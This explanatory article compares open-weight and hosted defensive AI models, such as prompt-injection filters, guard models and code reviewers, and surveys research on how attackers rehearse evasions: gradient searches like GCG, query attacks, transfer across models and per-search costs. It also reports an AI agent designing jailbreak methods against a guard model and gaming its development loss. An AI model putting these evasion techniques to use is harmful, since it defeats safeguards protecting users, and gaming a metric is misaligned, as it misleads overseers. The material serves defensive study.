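# Open-weight versus API-only defensive AI models, and attackers' ability to rehearse against them

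## What it means to rehearse against a defensive model

A defensive model is an AI model that people use to detect, block or analyse attacks on computer systems. Some classify files as malicious or harmless, some detect phishing pages, and some check the text going into a chatbot for hidden instructions. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained parameters that determine how it responds to any input, anyone can download and run. An API-only or hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and outsiders can only send it queries. Attackers rehearse by testing and adjusting an attack against a defence, or a copy of it, before using the attack on a victim. How a model is released largely determines how much rehearsal an attacker can do and who can see it.

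Suppose an attacker wants to plant instructions in a web page for a company's AI assistant to follow, and thousands of companies use the same filter to check pages before their assistants read them. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, released in July 2024, is a filter of this kind with public weights. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed 4,494,080 downloads in September 2026, though this is not a count of users because one organisation can download a model many times. Anyone who wants the file must give a name, a date of birth and a country, and accept a licence that forbids making malicious code. The attacker can then run the filter unobserved on a laptop, reword the page until the filter lets it through, and only then put the page online. Meta warned in the model's documentation that attackers may build inputs designed to mislead the released model.

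If Meta had kept the filter on its own servers, it could have logged and counted each of those tests as a query. But the companies would then have had to send every page to Meta, and outside researchers could not have inspected the model's internals for weak points. This leaves open whether a private copy helps the attacker more than it helps defenders who use the same model.

### Filters, detectors and reviewers

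Prompt Guard is a guard model, a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of another AI model. It sorts text into three classes: benign, "injection" (out-of-place commands in somebody else's material) and "jailbreak" (an attempt to override the rules of the model behind the filter). Its successor, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, has only two labels, benign and malicious, and also gives developers a numerical score. The open-weight guard models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead classify messages under a policy that the developer writes. An attacker with a copy of such a model still lacks the policy that a particular company wrote, so the copy is a less exact stand-in for the real target.

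Malware and phishing detectors, which are older, classify files, web pages or network traffic, and a commercial product often combines several models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a phishing detector in which several models each examine a different aspect of a page's image. Human analysts look at the pages that the models classify with low confidence.

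The newest kind of defensive model is the language model that reviews code or security alerts, and attackers have already begun to write text aimed at it. According to WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (2026), researchers at the security company ESET found a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that had no effect on how it ran but was meant to make an AI scanner stop reading before it reached the malicious part. ESET took this as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

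Defenders use all these models in two ways, for screening and for analysis. In screening, the model checks a page before it reaches the assistant, or a program before it runs, so a single miss lets the attack through. In analysis, a person uses the model to understand an attack that has already happened or a suspicious file that someone has set aside. Meta suggests using Prompt Guard both to filter inputs and to pick out the ones an investigator should look at first. Rehearsal helps an attacker more against screening. An analyst still has the file and can run a second model on it, or the same model after an update, so fooling the first one may only gain the attacker some time.

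A screening model must also let ordinary traffic through, which limits how strict its owner can make it. On a set of jailbreaks unlike its training data, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless inputs. On a harder set, with instructions buried in documents, it caught 71.4% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. It missed more than a quarter of the buried instructions even though no one had rehearsed against it.

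### What an attacker learns at each level of access

Evasion means making a harmful input that the defensive model judges harmless. For malware, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out, the altered program must also keep its malicious behaviour. How hard this is depends partly on what the attacker can see. With white-box access the attacker sees the model's parameters and internal values, and with black-box access only its answers. (Usage varies. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who know the training data too, and would put an attacker who has only the weights under "gray-box".) For rehearsal a finer scale is more useful. From most access to least:

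1. Public weights. For any input, the attacker can calculate which small changes would move the verdict towards "harmless" and by how much, instead of guessing. Tests are private, and only the attacker's own hardware limits their number. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, stress that developers can neither monitor such models centrally nor recall the copies already in circulation, though they also credit open weights with allowing more open research and testing.
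2. An installed closed model, meaning one with unpublished weights that the vendor ships inside software running on customers' machines. Whoever gets hold of the software can feed it inputs and read its verdicts, out of the vendor's sight if the machine is offline, and criminal services sell this kind of testing to malware writers. The weights also sit on the machine in some form, so a skilled attacker may be able to dig them out.
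3. An API that returns scores. The attacker sends an input and gets back a number, changes something, and sees whether the number went up or down. Enough of these comparisons give an estimate of what the weights would have shown directly. The provider receives every query.
4. An API that returns only "allowed" or "blocked". Most changes now teach the attacker almost nothing, because the answer stays the same. What the attacker can still do is find places where the verdict flips and search near them.
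5. No access. The attacker practises on a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hopes for transfer, which is the success of an input found on one model when it is used on another. The only other source of information is the live attack, which either gets through or doesn't.

The order is rough because it combines how much an attacker learns from each test with who can count the tests. An attacker learns less per test from an installed product that gives only a verdict than from an API that returns a score. But the installed product's vendor may never find out that anyone tested it, so an attacker who fears discovery may well prefer it.

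### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs an attacker might try would evade the model and still do their harm. Each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one input that works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past a filter, the filter would be very good. An attacker with 100 tries would have about a 1% chance of success, but that chance would reach 50% at roughly 6,900 tries and about 99.995% at 100,000. Prompt Guard is small enough to run without specialised hardware, and at an assumed ten inputs a second, 100,000 tries would take under three hours. Against a hosted model, the same tries would appear as 100,000 queries in the provider's log.

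A defender who tests at random does just as badly under this formula. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a clean result is very weak evidence that none exist. They recommend that the people who build a defence search for its failures deliberately, as an attacker would.

Attackers who search this way do better than blind sampling because they learn from each failed try. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. If each blind try had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 1,000 tries would have a less than 10% chance of producing one. These figures somewhat overstate attackers' chances, since NIST's figure isn't specific to security products. NIST also cites two studies, covering network traffic, malicious domains and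 phishing, which found that methods from fields such as images do not transfer readily because they produce inputs that could not exist in practice. A smaller reason is that near-copies of a failed input tend to fail too, so 1,000 variants of one file are less likely to include a success than 1,000 independent tries.

Many attackers don't search systematically. According to NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as deliberate evasions. Those attackers had made simple edits to the images, without optimisation. Meta likewise says that less motivated attackers mostly use common, easily detected techniques. Public weights make little difference to these attackers. The formula matters to attackers willing to spend an afternoon on it, and to anyone they share the result with.

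### Kerckhoffs's principle and trained detectors

Cryptographers settled a similar-looking question long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second required that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble, and the third that the key be easy to change. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) restates the second rule in its modern form, which is that a cryptosystem's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas adds that every secret in any security system is a potential point of breakage, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* argues that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. Anderson also notes that cryptographers assume, as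 standard practice, that the opponent knows the design.

Relying on secrecy for protection is called security by obscurity, and security researchers have a low opinion of it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, observe that this consensus rests more on collective experience than on written records or peer review. They also note that AI companies have recently used obscurity arguments to justify keeping models secret.

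The principle that a sound detector should survive publication fits trained detectors badly, so it does not by itself show that the AI companies are wrong. Carlini and colleagues, who apply the principle to machine learning, allow a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

A detector's weights have neither property. If Meta had kept Prompt Guard's 278,811,651 parameters private and someone had stolen them, Meta would have had to train another model rather than replace a short string. Even a new model might not have helped much, since NIST cites several papers in which different models learned overlapping decision boundaries. The attacker wants to find this boundary, which separates the inputs a model passes from those it blocks, and each answer from the model reveals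 a little of it. Someone who has a good cipher's algorithm still needs the key to read a message, but someone who has the whole detector usually needs nothing else to search it for attacks it misses.

Cryptographers can also often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. NIST says that no comparable information-theoretic proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many protections because they seem to work in practice.

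Some researchers have tried to protect classifiers with a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence in which the attacker knows the architecture and training data and can observe the classifier's output, but has no access to one secret component. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), a secret key controls how the system scrambles each image before classifying it. Kerckhoffs wanted keys to be easy both to store and to change. This key is easy to store, but changing it means retraining the model. Randomness that the system draws afresh for each input comes closer to what he wanted, and Carlini and colleagues accept it as a legitimate secret.

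Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but they don't have to publish it. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) applies the principle to detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically. It tests both ordinary and hardened detectors against an attacker who has every weight and parameter. If a vendor's detector holds up under such a test, releasing the weights helps attackers little. If the detector fails, its protection depends on how few tries the attacker gets.

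## Searching for missed inputs on a private copy

With public weights, an attacker can calculate which changes would bring a blocked input closer to passing, so a computer can search unattended for a version that passes.

### How the search works

The search needs a loss, which is a number measuring how far the model is from the verdict the attacker wants. For a classifier a natural choice is

L(x) = −log p(harmless | x)

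where x is the whole input and p is the probability the model assigns to "harmless". At a probability of 1% the loss is 4.6, at 50% it is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. A filter may block two inputs whose losses are far apart, and the loss lets the attacker tell the near miss from the hopeless attempt.

The attacker usually leaves the harmful part of the input unchanged and searches for a short piece of text to add to it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The attacker uses the model's gradient to estimate how replacing each token in the added text would change the loss, tries the most promising replacements, keeps those that lower the loss, and repeats. The attacker then tests the method on harmful inputs that weren't used to develop it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, works this way, and many later methods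 are variations on it. Attackers can also run GCG on many harmful requests at once to find a universal addition that works for all of them, though *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes that this takes a lot of computation.

An attacker who sees only scores can run much the same loop, but has to find good replacements by trying them. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million possible single-token replacements, and scoring each one takes a run of the model. An attacker with the weights can instead estimate the effect of all of them with one gradient calculation, which takes about as much compute as three runs. The estimates are rough, so the search still runs the model on a shortlist.

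*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much gradients help. The researchers ran 33 published search methods on equal computing budgets to make open models output random tokens. GCG, which uses gradients, reached an average loss of 4.43 across five models, while four methods that use no gradients ended between 10.5 and 15.7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those four, because the researchers had removed the prompt templates and outside judges that some of them rely on. Two other methods that use gradients did worse than all four.

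Public weights also let an attacker read the model's internal values as it processes an input. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) uses these values to guide a search against chat models. It also tests a version of GCG that adjusts the added text smoothly instead of one token at a time. This version ran about 33 times as fast as the original on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that both techniques may work less well on larger models, which may spread safety-related information more widely. The paper's measure of success is crude because it only checks the output for certain phrases, and one very small model became incoherent after the search.

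### AI agents that write the search method

Human researchers devised GCG and its descendants, but Panfilov and colleagues used AI agents to devise new methods, in most experiments Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received the 33 earlier methods, their results, and a program that scored any new method on a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote the code, ran it and read the score, without human direction.

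One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, one of OpenAI's open guard models. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested the methods on 40 requests the agent had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, running a new search for each. A search succeeded if the guard judged the request harmless. The best earlier method succeeded on 19 of the 40 (47.5%) and the best agent-made method on 32 (80%).

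The researchers ran the whole process twice, and the second agent could not see what the first had found. The two runs produced quite different algorithms with similar success rates, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky idea.

| Method | Loss on the development request | Average loss on the 40 new requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
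| MAC (earlier method) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO (earlier method) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| Agent's best, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's best, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The earlier methods did almost perfectly on the development request and much worse on new ones. TAO had the lowest development loss of the five but also the lowest success rate on new requests, so an attacker who checked only the development request would have picked the worst method. Late in the first run, the agent began gaming the development loss, which fell sharply without improving results on new requests.

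With only 40 requests in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90% for the agent's best method and from about 33% to 63% for the best earlier one. The paper also reports whichever method from each run scored highest on those same 40 requests, which slightly inflates the agents' results, though choosing the best of 33 earlier methods has a similar effect. In an abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Panfilov and colleagues reported earlier figures of up to 40% for the agent's methods and at most 10% for existing ones. The agents' methods lead in both versions, but the absolute rates are less reliable than the ranking.

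The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. In a separate experiment on the random-token task, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library, but 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. The corresponding losses for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 1.06 and 6.03. Both agents had internet access throughout, and Opus used it to find another published method. Panfilov and colleagues found that most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, with few new ideas. An attacker could do the same, since the earlier methods are public and the researchers have released the new ones with their code. The attacker wouldn't need the most expensive agent, since Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ran on a $20 subscription and matched Opus on the random-token task.

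The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse, partly because their methods need access to the target's gradients. This gives the owner of a hosted model some reassurance, but anyone who downloads an open guard model can compute its gradients.

### What one search costs

The test allowed 3×10^17 arithmetic operations per attack on the guard model. On a chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second, which is an assumption but a plausible one for Nvidia's H100, each attack takes

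3×10^17 ÷ 4×10^14 = 750 seconds

or about 12 and a half minutes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. One search therefore costs about 57 cents at the first price and 74 cents at the second. At the $4.50 on-demand rate in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* it costs 94 cents. If the chip managed only a quarter of the assumed speed, the search would take 50 minutes and cost $2.28 at the lowest of these prices.

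Running all 40 searches would take a little over eight hours and cost about $23, or 71 cents per success with the best agent-made method and $1.20 with the best earlier one. Evading this guard was already cheap before the agents improved the methods. The agents mainly made the search work on more requests within the same budget.

Developing a method costs more, but it is a one-time cost. The GPT-5.5 run on random tokens took about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments, on five of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Even at the H100 price, that comes to less than $450, plus a subscription.

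These sums assume a fresh search for every request. A universal input would spread the cost of one search over many requests. According to the survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), Mangaokar and colleagues built a universal prefix against guard models. *SALSA* (2026) instead trains a small generator on the results of earlier searches so that it can produce hundreds of new candidates within seconds. The attacker must still test them, which costs very little on a private copy.

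Finding some misses doesn't require a search. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed set of 50 attack variants on several defensive models. They ran two open-weight models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, on their own hardware, so none of that attack traffic left the machine. One short addition to phishing emails made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of those it had previously flagged, but the same addition made Prompt Guard 2 flag more injections.

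### What the attacker still has to get right

A success in *Claudini* means that the guard judged a harmful request harmless. The AI model behind the guard may still refuse to answer. Text attacks add to the harmful request but leave it intact, whereas changing malware may stop it from working. Attackers without access to a detector's gradients can still train a program by trial and error to alter malware so that it evades detectors, including commercial products.

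The private copy must also behave like the deployed one. A search's loss depends on everything the model reads, including the instructions around the attacker's text. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, these instructions include the company's own policy, so an input found with a guessed policy must still work when the real policy is worded differently. Panfilov and colleagues tested a compressed copy of the guard, with each weight stored in about four bits. A company that runs the model at higher precision might get different verdicts on borderline inputs.

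The text that the search added to get past the guard was largely unreadable, so a second layer, such as a simple check for gibberish, might catch much of it. If that layer independently passed 30% of these inputs, the attacker's success rate would fall from 80% to 24%. But an attacker who has copies of both layers can search for an input that gets past both, so multiplying the rates is only safe when they can't get a copy of the second layer.

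### Whether adversarial training has raised the cost

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it on the attacks that worked. This can work very well against familiar kinds of attack. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) covers attacks that append text to draw a guard's attention away from the harmful part. Before training, the guard let through 69.4% of the attacked inputs. After training, it let through 0.7% to 1.4% of attacks from the same families, even with wording it had not seen. The share of harmless inputs it wrongly flagged, among those built to resemble the attacks, rose slightly from 0.2% to 0.7%.

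Unfamiliar attacks are harder to stop. The same paper tested two defences that need no training. Both stopped every attack from the families used in training but let through about 23% from other families. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models and found that all did much worse on new prompts than on ones from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% on the benchmark prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that the benchmark prompts had leaked into the models' training data. *DARWIN* (2026) trains Qwen3Guard further, using an attack program to keep the attacks new. The program disguises both harmful and harmless prompts during training, and each disguise that fools the guard is immediately used to train it. The harmless prompts are included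 so that the guard doesn't learn to flag anything oddly formatted.

An attacker with the weights can start a new search against the retrained model. *Claudini* tests this on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an assistant rather than a guard, which its developers trained to resist injected instructions. The agents' best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, against 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. The agents had developed these methods on smaller, unrelated models, but the final search used SecAlign's own weights, so the test doesn't show whether an input found on one model works on another. The budget was 10^18 operations per attack, which on the same assumptions is about 42 minutes and $1.90. The search worked directly on tokens, and some of its results might not survive conversion to ordinary text and back, so an attacker who can send only text might do worse. *Claudini* gives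 no matching figure for the model without its special training, so it doesn't show how much that training added to the cost.

Other researchers try to make the search itself fail. *Snare* (2026) trains a model so that a search either stalls in a dead end or produces text with a recognisable fingerprint. Even if the attacker rehearsed privately, a defender might spot the fingerprint when the attack goes live. The dead ends look less secure, because most of the few new ideas that Claudini's agents had were ways of getting a search out of one.

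*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a more promising defence against injected instructions. The application labels each piece of text with its source, and the model gives less authority to text from outside. An attacker can change the words on a web page but not the label that marks them as web text, so the gradient provides nothing useful to the attacker. The approach cut the success rates of two searches with full knowledge of the weights by more than a factor of ten. Both searches used older methods, however, and Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least withstand agent-designed ones. The approach also does little for a filter that screens users' own requests, because the harmful and legitimate text come from the same person.

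On this evidence adversarial training has made known attacks much less useful against open models. It has not made a new search expensive.

### Rehearsing against a vulnerability scanner

Models that look for flaws in code allow another kind of rehearsal, in which the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Suppose a company checks its software with an open-weight scanner, and the source code is public or has leaked. An attacker can run the same scanner over the same code and read its report. The company has probably seen those flaws too and may have fixed them, so the attacker looks for flaws the scanner didn't report. This argument is based on how scanners work, not on observed attacks.

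Most of the code that the scanner passes is sound, so its output doesn't show which flaws it missed. The attacker has to find bugs another way, such as with a stronger model or personal skill, and can then use rehearsal to choose among them. If an attacker has found ten flaws and the scanner reports seven, the other three are better choices for an attack because they will probably stay unpatched for longer. A language model's reports can also vary from run to run, and a private copy makes it easy to repeat the scan. A flaw that the scanner catches in 10% of runs would escape 20 independent runs about 12% of the time (0.9^20). Twenty clean runs are therefore fairly good, but not conclusive, evidence that the scanner will miss a flaw.

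Keeping the weights private probably helps less for a code scanner than for a filter. The attacker needs only the scanner's reports, not gradients, and a request to scan a popular open-source library looks like one any customer might send. A provider could accept only code that customers can prove they own, but that would shut out people who check the open-source libraries they depend on.

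## Whether an input found on one copy works on other deployments

Companies run the same model with different settings, and many run a different model altogether, so an input that gets past an attacker's private copy may not get past every deployment. If it did, an open filter would not protect anyone for long, because a successful search for such an input can cost less than a dollar.

A rough measure of an input's reach is the share of deployments that miss it:

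share missed = sum over all models of (share of deployments using the model × transfer rate to that model)

The transfer rate is the fraction of inputs passing the private copy that also pass a deployment of the model in question. To take invented numbers, suppose that 60% of deployments run the model the attacker practised on, with a transfer rate of 0.9, and the other 40% run different models, with a rate of 0.05. Then

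0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56

so the average input gets past 56% of deployments. Nearly all of that comes from the shared model. If only 20% of deployments used it, the total would fall to 22%, even though nobody had improved any model.

This is an average over many inputs, and a particular input might pass almost every copy of the popular model or almost none. An attacker targeting one victim cares only about the transfer rate to that victim. The same calculation applies to a hosted model that many companies share, because an input that gets past it can reach all of them, although the attacker has to find that input without a private copy.

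### Identical weights and settings

A classifier such as Prompt Guard gives the same text the same score every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An input that passes by a clear margin on the attacker's laptop should therefore pass wherever the model runs with the same settings, and the transfer rate is close to 1.

Language models that write out their verdicts are less predictable, because they usually choose words partly at random. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on AI agents, and many didn't work reliably even on the model they had originally beaten. A detector should be steadier than an agent, since it gives one verdict rather than carrying out a series of steps. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*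 (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports that changing the randomness setting moved the success rate against GPT-4o by only 1.8 percentage points. Different inputs could succeed each time even if the overall rate stayed the same, but an attacker could run them repeatedly on a private copy to see which ones always pass.

### The same weights with different settings

Differences in threshold are the easiest for an attacker to overcome, and they mainly stop attackers who settle for the first input that works on their own copy. If a filter gives an input a 40% chance of being malicious, the input passes at a company that blocks everything above 50% but not at one that blocks everything above 30%. An attacker with the weights can keep searching until the score drops to 5%, which passes at both. A company could set its threshold below 5%, but it would then block more ordinary traffic.

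The attacker may also have to guess a company's policy prompt. The nearest evidence on how much a wrong guess matters concerns images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that guard models would flag them as unsafe. This attack causes false alarms rather than misses, but the search works in much the same way. The altered images fooled Llama Guard 3 Vision 98.9% of the time with the questions used during the search, and 82.8% of the time with new, realistic questions. The success rate of an older method that depended more on the search questions fell from 96.5% to 68.7%. Changing a company's policy might make more difference than changing a user's question, since the policy tells the model how to judge.

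Shi and colleagues also tested preprocessing, or changing an input before the model sees it. With smaller alterations to the images, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time without preprocessing, 71.2% after compression, 67.0% after blurring and 61.4% after smoothing. If every image that worked after preprocessing had also worked without it, then about 78% to 91% of the successful images transferred, depending on the method. An attacker who expected the preprocessing could include it in the search and might do better.

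Preprocessing works much better when it removes the part that the attacker changed. Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of edit that don't change a program's behaviour. Removing comments and certain compiler instructions completely defeated three of them and had no effect on the other two.

Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, but often not enough to stop inputs developed on the original model from working on the fine-tuned one. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) considered an attacker who has a public base model and wants to attack private models that companies have fine-tuned from it. The study developed inputs on several base models and tried them on five fine-tuned variants of each. Inputs from a variant's own base model worked significantly better than inputs from unrelated ones. The targets were chat models, but many defensive models are also made by fine-tuning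 a public base model. Google's guard model ShieldGemma, for example, is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2. So even if a company keeps its detector's fine-tuned weights secret, a closely related model may be public.

An attack made for one model is less likely to work on another generation with the same brand name. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed attacks across four generations of Google's Gemma chat models. The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation they were made for, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others.

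### A different model

Transfer between unrelated models can be very low. Shi and colleagues made altered images for each of four guard models and tried them on all four. The images succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the model they were made for, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. They attribute this to the models' different vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. The search had adjusted each image to suit one encoder, and those adjustments had little effect on the others.

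*APort Vault* (2026) found a similar pattern for attacks written in ordinary language. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models that decide whether to authorise a payment. Only 83 beat any model, and none beat more than five. Averaged across the 83, an attack that beat one model also beat about 5% of the other 13. The paper concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models, but would gain no general protection. Transfer was far higher in a separate test where the models' own instructions told them to comply, and 13 attacks beat 13 of the 14 models. This shows that a bad setting shared by many deployments can matter more than their weights.

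In the public competition, however, the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Inputs that beat a strong model may transfer better than those that beat a weak one because they are more likely to depend on something models have in common rather than a quirk of one model. If so, attackers would gain most from practising on the most robust model they can get. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and the targets were agents, not detectors.

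*Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts developed on the open model Llama 3.1-8B got past four guard models about 82% of the time on average. Two of the guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were moderation services that OpenAI hosts. Because the prompts were written to get past a chat model, this figure is better evidence of how well guards detect disguised requests in general than of transfer from one guard to another.

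### Practising on a stand-in

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer against a whole pipeline, in which one classifier checked requests to an open chat model and another checked its answers. Both classifiers were copies of Gemma 2 given written instructions and a few examples. The researchers let them reject 15% of harmless requests, which is stricter than most companies could tolerate. An existing attack that rephrases requests had a 0% success rate on a set of clearly harmful requests.

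The researchers then attacked the pipeline one component at a time. When they could see which component had blocked each attempt, they reached a 71% success rate. When they developed the inputs for the classifiers on a stand-in, built from Qwen3 models with simpler instructions, they reached 33% on the real target. Developing the attack on the stand-in took 15 hours of H100 time, compared with 507 for the attack on the target. At the $2.74 an hour used earlier, those hours cost about $41 and $1,390.

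The 33% probably overstates what a fully blind attacker would achieve. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best inputs by checking which ones transferred to the target's individual components. An attacker who couldn't test the components separately would have to guess, or try different combinations on the whole pipeline. Trying combinations would add to the 40 queries per request that the final attack needed, and the provider could see the extra queries. Dividing 33 by 71 also doesn't give a transfer rate, because the two attacks used different inputs and different amounts of computing.

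Even so, a one-in-three success rate for $41 is good for the attacker. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguards or closely related models, and to train safeguards on private data or build them from non-public base models.

A stand-in can also help an attacker without producing the finished input. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) attacked Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's hosted filter, which returns a label but no score. Their methods rank the words in a prompt by how much each affects the verdict, then alter the most important ones. The researchers compared rankings based on the hosted filter's labels with rankings from Protect AI v2, an open detector that returns scores.

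On 476 prompt injections, using the open detector's rankings raised the success rates of seven of the eight methods, one of them from 63.0% to 71.0%. The eighth method's rate fell slightly, from 62.2% to 61.6%. The jailbreak results are too noisy to conclude much from, since there were only 78 prompts and no method gained or lost more than three successes. In every case the researchers still tested the altered text on Microsoft's filter, so the open model made the search against the hosted filter more effective but didn't replace testing on it.

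### Code altered to pass AI reviewers

Sun and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether attacks that work on an open model also work on hosted ones. Using the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, they searched for strings that would make a reviewer call vulnerable code safe. They hid the strings in parts of a program that don't affect how it runs, using the five kinds of edit mentioned above. They then reused the strings unchanged on six other models. The table shows how often each model missed a flaw that it had caught in the original code.

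| Reviewer | Access | Best single kind of edit | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | open | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | open | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| CodeAstra | open | 78.6% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | open | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | hosted | 71.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | hosted | 28.1% | 44.0% |

Success carried over, though less well to GPT-5-mini. The last column overstates how often an attacker with only one chance would succeed, because that attacker has to pick a kind of edit without knowing which will work. Against GPT-5-mini, the success rate would be 28% with the best kind of edit and 11% with the worst. GPT-5-mini also flagged 54% of harmless functions, so some of its resistance may come from flagging too much.

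Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker has the target's own weights. When the only edit was renaming a variable, strings developed on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 27% of the time, while strings developed on the target itself succeeded 93% of the time. The search on the target took about 20 hours on one H100, or roughly $55. Strings from much smaller substitute models succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time. For some other edits, strings developed on another model did better. With one kind of edit, they succeeded against CodeAstra 43% of the time, compared with 17% for strings developed on CodeAstra itself, perhaps because the search on CodeAstra got stuck. Across all five edits combined, using the target's own weights gave the higher success rate on each of the three models where the researchers tried both approaches.

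Older hosted code reviewers also had weaknesses in common. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) found that code edits developed with GPT-4o also consistently misled Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Misleading comments in the code have produced more mixed results. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) used them to make four detectors miss 91% to 100% of the flaws they had previously caught. Two of the detectors were small open models and two ran on OpenAI's hosted models. All four gave too much weight to safety claims they couldn't check. But the attack rewrote the comments separately for each detector, using that detector's explanations, so these figures show a common weakness and don't measure transfer.

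In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote misleading comments and tested them, without revising them, on five commercial and three open models. The comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. This is likely because they were not revised, although Thornton also tested stronger models.

In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried Wu and Nita-Rotaru's method on newer hosted models. It got vulnerable code approved in only 2 of 159 cases each with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because it had five attempts per flaw here but up to 60 in the original study, and the new reviewers could also run the code.

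A method that revised the code itself in response to the reviewer's objections did better, succeeding in 33 cases with Sonnet 5 and 25 with GPT-5.5. Gong and colleagues then ran the 33 successful attacks against altered reviewers, again with feedback over five rounds. Replacing Sonnet 5 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 stopped 18 of them. Keeping Sonnet 5 but changing its review procedure, for example by telling it to check the root cause of the vulnerability, stopped 20 to 23. None of these reviewers rejected the genuine fixes for the same 33 flaws.

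On this evidence, changing a reviewer's settings can protect it at least as well as changing its model. But both figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked these 33 attacks for having succeeded once, and some might have failed on a second run against the original reviewer.

These newer tests all depend on feedback from the target or on comments written in advance. They don't show how well strings developed on an open model would work against Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.5, and Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini may be a poor guide to those two models.

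### Weaknesses that do not depend on the weights

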